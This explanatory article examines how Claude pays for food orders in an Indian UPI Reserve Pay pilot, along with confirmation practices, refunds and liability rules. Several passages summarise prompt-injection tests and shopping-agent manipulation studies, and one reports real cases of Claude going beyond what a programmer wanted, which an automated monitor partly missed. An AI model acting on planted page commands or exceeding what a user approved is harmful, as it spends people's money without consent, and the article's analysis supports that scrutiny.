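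The press release may have left out a step, since Razorpay's other descriptions suggest that Claude does ask each time. In its blog post on the launch, Razorpay combines the same three requests and writes that the agent "confirms once" before completing the transaction. This probably means that the agent asks the user, although the wording has the agent doing the confirming. Razorpay also promises in the post that users needn't "manually approve each step", which is compatible with one approval at the end. It writes that in trials inside the merchants' own apps, the AI "seeks lightweight approval" before it buys. An interview with Razorpay's Rahul Kothari, republished by Infinity Compliance as *India must lead agentic payment regulation*, includes a similar example, a dinner for two for under Rs 800, in which the chatbot pays after the user confirms.

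The pilot most likely asks for one confirmation per order. But Razorpay has not stated that an order will fail without one.

### Who makes sure that Claude asks

The issuing bank doesn't see the user's confirmation in the chat, so it can't require one. Razorpay doesn't seem to check for one either, since the payment request in its merchant guide has no field for the user's reply. Any such check would have to come from the merchant or Claude.

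Swiggy has published more than the pilot's other merchants about how AI assistants place orders. Its public connector, which lets an assistant such as Claude use Swiggy, accepted only cash until July 2026, according to Swiggy's *Pay in Chat* (2026). The connector's documents therefore don't describe the February pilot, but they show how one of its merchants handles confirmation.

An assistant orders restaurant food through the connector with a single command, *place_food_order*. Swiggy's instructions for the command tell agents to show the items, the costs, the payment method and the full delivery address, ask whether to go ahead, and wait for a clear yes. For the grocery command, *checkout*, Swiggy adds that the agent must never proceed without explicit permission, "regardless of previous instructions". Claude should therefore still ask, even if the user has told it to stop asking.

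These are instructions to the agent, and the command includes no proof that the agent followed them. It has fields for a delivery address and an optional payment method, but none for the user's answer or the total they agreed to. An agent that skipped the question would send the same command as one that asked. In the sample program in Swiggy's *Order food end-to-end*, the question to the user appears only as a comment, a note for programmers that the computer ignores, and the next line places the order.

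Swiggy's developer checklist, *Ship to production*, also states that no order should go through unless the user has seen and confirmed the items and the total. It is up to the developer to comply. Swiggy's *confirm_order* describes another command, `confirm_order`, which completes an order once the payment has succeeded. Despite its name, the command has nothing to do with the user's agreement.

With ordinary UPI, the PIN gives the user a second chance to stop an order they never agreed to. Zomato's public connector takes payment by QR code, according to Anthropic's directory page, *Zomato*, so if Claude placed an order there without asking, the user could ignore the payment request. Reserve Pay removes this second chance, so the chat confirmation matters more in the pilot than in the public connectors.

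According to Swiggy's *get_payment_options* page, a user's Swiggy Money balance is charged as soon as the agent places the order, without the extra step of opening a UPI app. The page also lists Reserve Pay as a possible payment option but doesn't explain how an order paid that way would work.

Anthropic makes the broadest promise, saying in its help page *How Claude suggests connected apps* that Claude checks with users before it books, buys or reserves anything, and that "Claude doesn't transact on its own." Its wording is slightly more cautious in an April 2026 announcement, *New connectors in Claude for everyday life*, which says Claude is "designed to check with you first". Neither page mentions the Indian pilot.

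Anthropic could keep this promise in two ways. Claude could ask in the conversation, which depends on its training and instructions. Or the Claude app could hold the ordering command until the user taps a button, which would work even if Claude didn't ask. Anthropic's software already has controls of the second kind. Companies can set a connector's tools to run always, only with approval or never, and individual users can have Claude ask before each use of a particular tool, as Anthropic explains in its connector guide. Anthropic also makes approval the default for outside tools in agents that developers build on Claude, but developers can switch it off.

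A recent change makes it less clear when the app will ask for confirmation. Anthropic announced in an October 2026 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its paid plans. In auto mode, the user no longer approves each action. Instead, an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. According to Hartherz's developer note on connector settings, *Claude*, even tools marked as needing approval count as allowed in this mode.

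In December, Anthropic's help page still included the promise about purchases. The two policies are compatible if Claude asks about purchases in the conversation anyway, or if the automated check makes an exception for them. Anthropic hasn't said which applies, or whether auto mode affects the pilot. Based on the public evidence, the confirmation depends mainly on Claude asking for it.

### If the confirmation is optional

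The user's confirmation in the chat doesn't reduce Claude's spending authority, because the payment system doesn't check for it. A reliable confirmation can still keep Claude from using all of that authority. Without one, the user's original request is their only consent to the goods, and Claude resolves every ambiguity in that request without the user's help.

For some purchases, it may be acceptable for an agent to pay without asking each time. Seth imagines telling an agent to keep the household stocked for less than Rs 2,000 a week, and a question about every packet of rice would defeat the purpose. NPCI's planned protocol for agents is meant to allow small payments without approval of each transaction. Apetrei reports that later uses could include agents that order in response to a sale, when the user might not be in the chat to approve the order. Pine Labs' P3P already works without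 approval of each transaction.

Tighter limits on an agent's payments can partly replace a confirmation. On 24 November 2026, Cashfree introduced an invite-only wallet from which AI assistants can pay household bills. The user sets the amount, the number of payments and the expiry date for each task, according to Makhana Mornings' *Cashfree's AI bill payments* (2026). If the user allows one electricity payment of up to Rs 1,500 this week, the agent has little room for error, but it could still pay an incorrect bill because, as Makhana Mornings notes, a spending limit doesn't check the invoice.

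Reserve Pay has no such limit on the number of payments, so skipping the confirmation is riskier there. Cashfree keeps the user's approval in its checkout for shopping agents, according to Business Standard's *Cashfree makes its checkout readable for AI agents to speed up payments* (2026).

Claude could also ask only when an order is unusual, for example when the restaurant or address is new, or the total is above a sum the user has chosen. This would spare people the question on their regular orders. The merchant could enforce the chosen sum, but Claude would have to judge what else counts as unusual.

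### Three orders that go wrong

Suppose a user has Rs 3,000 in a reserve and Claude asks for confirmation every time. How much asking helps depends on the error.

| Error | Does the confirmation catch it? | Does the reserve catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right price, wrong dish | Yes, if the summary matches the basket and the user reads it | No |
| The total rises after the user says yes | No | Only if the new total is more than the remaining balance |
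| A product page misleads Claude | Sometimes, if the summary reveals the problem | No, though it limits the loss |

Suppose the user asks for a paneer biryani and Claude puts a chicken biryani in the basket. Both cost Rs 320. The payment passes every check the bank can make, so only the user can stop it, and for a vegetarian the mistake matters much more than the money. The user will probably notice the word "chicken" in a short summary.

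If Claude writes the summary from its memory of the conversation, it may write "paneer" when the cart contains chicken. Swiggy reduces this risk by telling agents to fetch the current cart before asking the user to confirm. It would be safer still if the merchant's software displayed the cart directly in the chat, so the user could check Claude's summary against a list Claude didn't write.

If a discount ends after the user agrees to Rs 640 but before Claude places the order, the total could rise to Rs 710 without the user's agreement. For ordinary UPI payments, Swiggy doesn't place the order if the price or stock changes, and the agent has to ask the user to review the cart, according to Swiggy's *Pay with UPI end-to-end*. Nobody has described an equivalent check for Reserve Pay. Without one, the merchant would request Rs 710 and the bank would pay it.

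A simple remedy would be to include the total the user accepted in the ordering command, so that the merchant could refuse to charge more. Swiggy's public command has no field for this total.

The user's single confirmation could also lead to two orders and two debits. If the connection drops just after Claude places an order, Claude may not know whether it went through. Swiggy warns developers that its server doesn't remove duplicate food orders, so an agent must check whether the order exists before trying again. Swiggy's grocery service may reject a likely duplicate.

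A seller might falsely describe its crisps as free of an ingredient that the user avoids. If Claude relies on this claim, it recommends the crisps and repeats the claim in the summary, and the user agrees because of it. The user might spot an unfamiliar brand or a high price, but can't compare the crisps with better products that Claude left out. The bank sees an allowed merchant and an affordable sum, so neither the user's confirmation nor the bank's check reliably catches the error.

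### How easily a product page sways an AI shopper

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that shopping agents respond strongly to how a shop presents its products. The researchers built a test shop and had AI agents choose among products such as fitness watches and staplers. They randomly shuffled the products' positions, varied prices and ratings, and added tags that marked items as sponsored, endorsed or scarce. Position alone significantly changed what the agents chose. The researchers also had another AI rewrite a product's description using competitors' sales data, and some of the rewrites won the product a substantial share of the market.

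*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports more than 80,000 trials of 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. A higher rating made 14 of the 17 models 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to choose a product. The models reacted more strongly than people did to every influence in the study. This applies to Razorpay's Swiggy example, in which the user asks for a "highly rated" restaurant. Customer ratings are often a poor guide to quality, and an agent that treats them as nearly decisive may ignore other things the user cares about.

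Sellers will have agents too, and Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses, from search through negotiation to payment. Researchers can use it to measure how well customers do and how vulnerable their agents are to manipulation. In the Claude pilot, however, Claude seems to read ordinary menus and listings, so for now sellers can influence it mainly through the text on the page.

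The models in these studies are now more than a year old, and newer ones are much better at resisting commands that attackers hide in material the models read. Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and published the results in August 2026. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. No attack worked against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With the extra safeguards off, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was 0.09%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's coding tool with automatic review, 5.83% of attacks succeeded.

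This is good evidence that a hidden command on a product page is unlikely to make Claude act against the user, but it is weaker evidence about how Claude responds to ordinary salesmanship. An agent that ignores every planted command may still give too much weight to a five-star rating or a flattering description. Seth worries about a platform steering an agent towards a more expensive product, which could happen without anything that would count as an attack in a security test.

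### How carefully people read before they approve

The best figures on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which can ask permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't by itself prove that users were careless.

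Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment, for which a research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

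A food order is easier to judge than a computer command. Most people know what they want for dinner, and they rarely place 50 orders in a sitting. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own projects at risk. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. That figure may be more relevant here, because an order summary sets out the complete result in plain language, which makes it closer to a plan than to a single command.

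People will therefore probably catch wrong dishes more often than the testers caught dangerous commands, though nobody has published a comparable experiment on food orders. The decline over a session still suggests that Claude should ask for approval once, with a complete summary at the end. If it asks for separate approval of the restaurant, the address, the payment method and any extras, the user may be tapping "yes" without reading by the time the total appears.

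An automated check could also compare the basket with the request and stop a Rs 1,400 dinner when the limit was Rs 1,000. It would do less well when the user's words are ambiguous. In an earlier test, an automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a programmer wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had already consented to. Shopping has the same problem, because a yes to last week's "usual groceries" doesn't clearly cover a larger basket today.

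### AP2 and a confirmation that others can check

Google's AP2 protocol would let companies other than Anthropic verify what the user agreed to by tying a payment to a digitally signed record of the user's decision. A user who is present can sign the finished cart, while one who wants the agent to shop later can sign an instruction with conditions such as a maximum price.

For the samosa order, the record would contain the items and the total, and the user would sign it on their phone. Zomato, Razorpay and the bank could then each check the signature before any money moved. If the user had signed for Rs 640, a request for Rs 710 wouldn't match. An agent that skipped the confirmation would have no signature to send, so the order would fail as long as someone in the chain required one.

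Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards, and the protocol has reached version 0.2, according to AP2's documentation. NPCI and Razorpay have not said that the Claude pilot uses AP2.

Adopting it would require merchants to produce carts in a standard form. For the bank to check those carts, UPI would also have to carry the record or some proof of it. AP2's developers argue that a collection of incompatible systems would be worse, because it would cost merchants more and shut out small businesses. They also present the additional transaction data as an advantage, partly for detecting fraud. But users could lose some privacy, because a bank that now sees only a payment to Zomato might learn what its customer ordered, unless the design hid the items from it.

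A signature shows that the user's device approved a cart, but not that the user read it. The chicken biryani and the crisps with the false label would both go through with a valid signature. Someone who took over the phone could produce signatures that looked genuine.

Signing an instruction gives weaker protection than signing a cart. A signed instruction such as "Italian dinner for two under Rs 1,000" would let the bank or the merchant enforce the budget, which Reserve Pay can't do, but Claude would still choose the food. Signing every cart would restore much of the control that a PIN gives in an ordinary purchase, but would add a step to each order.

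## Stopping payments, getting money back and bearing losses

If an unwanted order isn't caught in the chat, the user can revoke the reserve, cancel the order or try to reverse the payment. These steps are easy to confuse. If Claude orders the wrong dinner, revoking the reserve stops the merchant from taking more money, but it doesn't cancel the order or reverse the payment already made.

| Action | Who decides | What it does | What it doesn't do |
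| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revoke the reserve | The user | Stops future debits and frees the remaining money | Cancel an order or return money already paid |
| Cancel the order | The merchant, under its own policy | Stops the goods, if there is still time | Prevent further orders or guarantee a refund |
| Reverse the payment | The merchant, or the banks after a dispute | Returns money to the user's account | Prevent further debits |

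Razorpay's claim that users can instantly revoke consent for payments by AI agents is mostly right. Razorpay has also promoted these payments as reversible, but a payment can be reversed only if the merchant refunds it or loses a dispute over it. In Cashfree's version of Reserve Pay, the merchant's software sends the refund command, and the customer has no equivalent.

A refund should still arrive after the user has revoked the reserve, because it goes to the account as an ordinary UPI refund. The user therefore doesn't need to keep the reserve open while waiting for it. But revoking the reserve does not cancel the order. If the merchant charges on delivery, the goods may still arrive, and the user may owe money for them.

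### Where to revoke a reserve, and how fast it works

NPCI requires each merchant's app to have a clearly marked option, under the user's profile, to change or revoke a reserve. Its prescribed screens also show users removing a reserve in the UPI app. In both apps, the system must confirm the removal. On paper, this settles the payment companies' disagreement about where a user can cancel.

Some mandates may be irrevocable. Cashfree says it depends on the merchant's category. Share trading is the most likely exception, since a clearing corporation needs to be sure the money will be there when a trade settles. A food delivery company has no such need, so it is hard to explain why a setting in Razorpay's sample link seems to make a grocery mandate irrevocable.

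If the RBI's E-mandate Framework covers Reserve Pay, an irrevocable reserve would also violate it, because the Framework requires the issuing bank to let customers withdraw a mandate at any time. The bank must check a second factor before it accepts the withdrawal, so the user would need their PIN to stop payments as well as to start them. This adds a few seconds but keeps a stranger from cancelling someone's mandates.

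Razorpay's chief operating officer, Rahul Kothari, was more cautious about instant revocation than the company was in its publicity. In a Hindustan Times interview republished by Infinity Compliance, he said users fear losing control more than they fear AI payments. He listed instant revocation, real-time tracking and spending limits as things the company still had to solve. Since a cancellation can fail, users should wait for confirmation before assuming the reserve is gone.

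If a user tells Claude to stop, Claude may well obey, but the mandate stays active at the bank, and the merchant can still debit the reserve for orders from the app or another assistant. Neither Razorpay nor NPCI has described a way for Claude to revoke a reserve on the user's behalf.

### What the alerts contain

Users can't react to a debit they don't know about, and those who have turned off notifications for their UPI app would miss the push notifications that NPCI requires.

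On 24 June, the Reserve Bank of India (2026) issued new rules on fraudulent payments that add other ways to reach the customer. They apply to payments from 1 January 2027. The rules have separate versions for seven types of bank, according to the accompanying press release, *RBI Issues Amendment Directions on ‘Review of Framework of Limiting Customer Liability’* (Reserve Bank of India, 2026). The details here come from the version for rural co-operative banks. Fox Mandal's *RBI Revises Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Transactions* (2026) describes the same main rules for commercial banks.

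Under these rules, a bank must send an instant SMS for every electronic payment above Rs 500, and an email for payments of any size if it has the customer's email address. Below Rs 500, each bank decides whether to send an SMS. An agent could therefore place twenty orders of Rs 450, Rs 9,000 in all, without the bank having to send any SMS.

Each alert must include details such as the amount, time and payee. The SMS must also give a number that the customer can reply to immediately to object. Replying is the quickest way to report a bad debit, but the alert won't show what Claude bought. A customer who often orders from Zomato may see "Zomato, Rs 640" and assume the debit is correct.

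The bank's system must record when it delivered each alert and when the customer replied. These records could help either side in a dispute. According to Economic Laws Practice's *RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026), banks may treat a long silence after an alert as a sign of negligence.

### An unwanted order after a minute, an hour and a week

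In a hypothetical case, a user has a Rs 3,000 reserve at a food delivery company that charges as soon as it accepts an order. At 7 pm on Monday 11 January 2027, Claude places a Rs 900 order that the user didn't want, followed by another for Rs 700 at 7.40 pm and a third for Rs 800 on Thursday.

| When the user notices | Already debited (Rs) | Saved by revoking the reserve (Rs) | Chance of cancelling the food |
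| --- | ---: | ---: | --- |
| Monday, 7.01 pm | 900 | 2,100 | Good, if the kitchen hasn't started |
| Monday, 8 pm | 1,600 | 1,400 | Poor for the first order, better for the second |
| The following Monday | 2,400 | 600 | None |

After one minute, the payment has already gone through. The user should cancel the order first, because that option expires soonest, and then revoke the reserve. If the merchant accepts the cancellation, it can refund the Rs 900, and the user loses no money.

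An hour later, the first meal has probably arrived. The user can ask for a refund, but the restaurant cooked what the order specified, so the merchant has little reason to give one unless it values the customer's goodwill. Revoking the reserve now prevents the Thursday order but not the one at 7.40.

A user who waits a week may also miss the Reserve Bank's reporting deadline. If the fault lay with a company between the customer and the bank, such as a payment company, the customer bears no loss if they report the payment within five calendar days. There is no deadline if the bank itself was at fault. For Monday's two orders, the five-day deadline passed on Saturday 16 January. For Thursday's order, it runs until 19 January, so a user who reports all three on the 18th is in time for only one. Who bears the loss on the other two depends on the bank's own policy.

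These deadlines don't help if Claude misunderstood the user, because the rules cover only fraudulent payments, which include unauthorised ones. The user then depends on the merchant for a refund, however quickly they report the mistake.

UPI also has a dispute process, known as a chargeback, in which the customer's bank can demand the money back from the merchant's side. NPCI's *Addendum to OC-184 Modification in UPI chargeback rules and procedures* (2025) describes a cap of ten chargebacks for each bank account and five for payments from one payer to the same payee. The addendum lifted both caps for fraudulent payments from 15 March 2025, but doesn't state the period over which the caps run. If a faulty agent placed twenty unwanted orders with one merchant and the bank didn't treat them as fraud, the user could dispute only five within that period.

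### The proposed stop switch

The Reserve Bank's draft of November 2026 proposes letting customers set spending limits and freeze outgoing payments with a "stop switch". Mithun MK, in *RBI draft*, describes the switch as a one-tap control. It would block new debits that the customer initiates, and new mandates and standing instructions. It would also prevent anyone from registering the account on another UPI app, so a thief could not set one up on a different phone.

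The switch would not stop existing recurring mandates. Banks could still collect loan instalments and other dues, and any lien already on the account (a hold that gives someone else a claim on the money) would remain.

None of the exemptions that MK lists mentions Reserve Pay by name, but the switch probably wouldn't block debits from a reserve. The merchant's side starts each debit, so it doesn't look like a payment the customer initiates. If Reserve Pay counts as recurring, the exemption for existing mandates would also cover it. A customer could argue the opposite, because Business Standard says the switch is meant to disable "all future outward debits", and an irregular food order doesn't clearly fit any of the exemptions. The final wording would need to specify whether the switch applies to Reserve Pay.

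A user who saw Claude placing unwanted orders and only pressed the switch might therefore find more debits later. These would not exceed the reserve's remaining balance, because the switch would block the new mandate needed to renew it. Revoking the reserve is the safer first step, and the switch is more useful if the user suspects that a thief has access to the whole account.

The Reserve Bank could remove the doubt by making the switch suspend reserves for shopping. Merchants could fairly object, since a taxi driver halfway through a trip has relied on the reserve for the fare. An exception for orders placed before the customer pressed the switch would cover most of these cases, but the bank would need to know when each order was placed, and the published payment steps don't include that information.

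The draft's spending limits might not cover Reserve Pay either. *RBI Eyes ‘Stop Switch’ For Bank Accounts* (Yadav, 2026) describes one of them as a daily limit for each recipient. If it covered reserves, a limit of Rs 1,000 a day for Zomato would spread a Rs 10,000 reserve over at least ten days. Customers could also turn off a payment channel during chosen hours, which would let them block orders in the middle of the night if the setting applied to reserves.

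Another proposal would let a customer name a trusted person, who would have an hour to approve or reject each large transfer. Yadav notes that the proposal exempts UPI and payments to merchants, so it wouldn't affect an agent's shopping. According to Business Standard, the Reserve Bank also considered a one-hour delay for certain high-value transfers in an April discussion paper, but left it out of the November draft.

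Comments on the draft close on 14 December. Most of it would take effect on 1 July 2027, but a wider definition of bank negligence would apply from 1 January. Under that definition, a bank would be negligent if it failed to offer or enforce the new payment controls.

Some Reserve Pay users would get no switch, because the draft exempts several types of bank, including regional rural banks. Two of the eight banks on Cashfree's list for savings accounts, Kerala Gramin Bank and Karnataka Grameena Bank, are regional rural banks.

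### How the liability rules work

The rules that apply from January 2027 divide fraudulent payments by who was at fault:

- If the bank was negligent, it must reverse the payment, even if the customer never reported it. Negligence includes system failures and missing alerts.
- If the fault lay elsewhere in the payment system, the customer pays nothing provided they report it within five calendar days. The rules call this a third-party breach.
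- If the customer was negligent, for example by sharing a PIN or installing a malicious app, the customer bears the loss until they report it.
- The bank bears the loss from any unauthorised payment made after the customer's report.

The bank must prove that the customer is liable, and must resolve a complaint about a domestic payment within 45 days. If the money came from a credit card, the bank must provide a temporary credit within five days. The customer can't spend this credit, but pays no interest on the disputed amount in the meantime. A customer whose reserve was on a savings account gets no temporary credit and may wait the full 45 days for the money.

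Older rules apply to payments in the pilot until the end of 2026. Economic Laws Practice explains that they also put the burden of proof on the bank, but deal mainly with unauthorised payments and count reporting deadlines in working days.

Both sets of rules depend on whether the customer authorised the payment, which is unclear when an AI agent makes it. In its March draft of the new rules, the Reserve Bank of India (2026) defined authorised payments to include those a customer approved through a standing instruction or mandate. This would have covered nearly every Reserve Pay debit, whatever Claude had bought. The June version for rural co-operative banks has no such definition. Under that version, a payment is unauthorised if the customer didn't authorise it, including when a bank's negligence or a third-party breach caused it.

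A bank could still argue that the PIN authorised every debit within the reserve. The user's best reply is that the E-mandate Framework applies the liability rules for unauthorised transactions to payments under e-mandates. That provision would have little point if a valid mandate made every payment authorised. But it may be meant only for debits outside the mandate's terms, and the Framework may not cover Reserve Pay at all.

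Courts have been reluctant to treat a successful security check as proof of consent. In *Subodh Korde v. HDFC Bank* (2026), the Bombay High Court ordered the bank to repay about Rs 38 lakh to the victim of a SIM-swap fraud, in which criminals take over someone's phone number. Economic Laws Practice reports that the court held that proof of an OTP or authentication did not justify refusing the customer a refund. A food order through an agent the customer chose is quite different, but a bank would have trouble relying on the PIN alone if someone else had placed the order.

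### Four losses and who would bear them

| What happened | Did the user authorise the payment? | Who would probably bear the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A thief orders through Claude on a stolen phone | Disputed | The bank, if it accepts that the payment was unauthorised and can't prove negligence |
| The merchant takes money for an order that doesn't exist | Probably not | The merchant, the payment company or the bank |
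| Claude misreads the request | Almost certainly, as the bank sees it | The user, unless another company chooses to pay |
| Someone deceives Claude | Usually, as the bank sees it | The user, unless the merchant refunds the order |

A thief with an unlocked phone may be able to order through Claude without knowing the UPI PIN. The user never agreed to the purchase, so in ordinary language it is unauthorised, but the bank sees a debit under a mandate that the user approved. If the bank accepts that the payment was unauthorised, it has to show that the user was negligent. The Reserve Bank's examples of negligence don't include leaving a phone unlocked, but they aren't exhaustive.

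Reporting a stolen phone may not be enough to make the bank bear later losses. Under the rules, the bank bears them once the customer has reported a fraudulent payment, and the rules specifically mention lost debit and credit cards but not lost phones. A user whose phone disappears should therefore also revoke any reserves, if they can reach their accounts from another device, and report the first suspicious debit as soon as it appears.

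Under the June rules, customers who lose money to fraud through their own negligence can get back 85% of the net loss, up to Rs 25,000, if the loss was no more than Rs 50,000. A user who lost a full Rs 10,000 reserve would get Rs 8,500. The customer must report the fraud within five days to both the bank and the national cybercrime portal or helpline. Each person can claim only once in their life, and the scheme covers only the first year of payments under the new rules.

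Users have the strongest claim when the merchant shouldn't have taken the money at all, for example because its system charged twice for one order. The merchant will usually refund a clear duplicate. If it refuses, the user's protection depends on what caused the error. A fault in Razorpay's software would probably count as a third-party breach, because the rules list payment aggregators (companies that collect payments for merchants) as a possible source. The rules don't name merchants, but a customer could argue that "elsewhere in the system" includes them. If the bank processed one request twice, it would have to reverse the payment, with no deadline for the customer to report the error.

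The user is worst off when Claude misreads the request. If Claude orders chicken biryani instead of paneer, the merchant has delivered what the order specified, the bank has paid a valid debit, and nobody has committed fraud. The payment almost certainly counts as authorised, even though the user didn't want that dish.

A bank would probably reject a claim that Claude's mistake was a third-party breach. The argument for the claim is that neither the bank nor the customer caused the mistake. If the bank accepted it, the payment would be unauthorised by definition, and the bank would have to reverse it if the customer reported it in time. But the intermediaries on the Reserve Bank's list, such as payment gateways and telecom companies, help a payment or its security checks go through. Claude chose the wrong food, and the payment itself worked correctly. It also isn't obvious that banks should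 insure the choices of an assistant they can't see.

Rather oddly, a user who carelessly shares a PIN with a fraudster may recover 85% of the loss, but a careful user whose agent buys the wrong thing has no claim under the same rules.

When someone deceives Claude, the outcome depends on how they do it. If a seller falsely describes its crisps as free of an ingredient, the money still goes to a real merchant for a real order, so the user's complaint is about the goods and belongs with the merchant. If an attacker instead tricks Claude into sending groceries to another address, the case is closer to that of the stolen phone, and the user has a better argument that they never authorised the purchase. But the attacker may not have stolen a credential, so the payment may not fit the part of the fraud definition that covers stolen credentials.

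The rules also offer weak protection to people who are tricked into making a payment. The Reserve Bank of India has noted that such victims start and authenticate the payment themselves. The March draft listed customers tricked into paying willingly, but the June text lists only unauthorised payments, stolen credentials and coercion. Economic Laws Practice takes a more generous view, saying that banks can no longer dismiss victims of manipulation just because they technically authorised a payment. That is clearly right for customers who paid under threat, but less certain for those who believed a lie, and even less certain for those whose agent acted on one.

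### Who should pay for an agent's mistakes

The article on Kothari's interview raises the questions of who is liable when an AI makes an error, and whether a wrong purchase is a fraud dispute, a product dispute or something the existing rules don't cover. Under the Reserve Bank's rules, a wrong purchase is mostly not a fraud dispute. It is also doubtful whether the merchant owes anything if it delivered what Claude ordered.

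Kothari suggested that any change in liability should be "step based", but didn't give a detailed scheme. He may have meant that responsibility should pass from one company to the next at each step of a purchase, or that it should rise with the size of the payment. He also suggested requiring the user's consent for payments above a certain value, which fits the second meaning a little better.

If each company were responsible for its own step of a purchase, the AI company would pay when the basket didn't match the request, the merchant when the delivery didn't match the basket, and the bank or payment company when the debit didn't match the order. This would give each company a reason to prevent the errors it can control. It would also favour Razorpay, since the most likely mistakes happen before its software handles the payment.

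A scheme of this kind needs evidence from every step. Anthropic has the conversation, the merchant has the order and the bank has the debit. To show that Claude misread a request, the user would need the chat, and Anthropic, the company best placed to explain the error, would also have to pay for it. In October 2026, Visa's Rishi Chhabra called for traceable transactions, which would help provide this evidence. According to Business Standard's report on his panel, which also included speakers from Juspay and Amazon Pay, clear rules on authorisation, authentication and liability are essential to trust in agent payments.

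For small purchases, investigating the mistake could easily cost more than the food. Under a simpler rule, the merchant would refund a wrong order up to a modest amount and recover the money from the AI company. Merchants would worry about customers who eat the food and then falsely blame Claude for a wrong order, and they could reasonably ask for a limit on the number of claims. Leaving the loss with the user is cheaper to administer and may be tolerable for a Rs 320 meal in a small pilot, but it gives the companies less reason to fix a fault that costs many users a small amount each.

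NPCI also plans a liability framework for agent payments, according to the unnamed sources whose account Apetrei summarised in September 2026, but they gave no details. The framework was expected to accompany the protocol that is now on hold, partly over liability. NPCI's rules already bind the banks and payment apps on its network, but it would probably need an AI company's agreement before it could make that company pay for its agent's mistakes. NPCI could make that agreement a condition of registering the agent.
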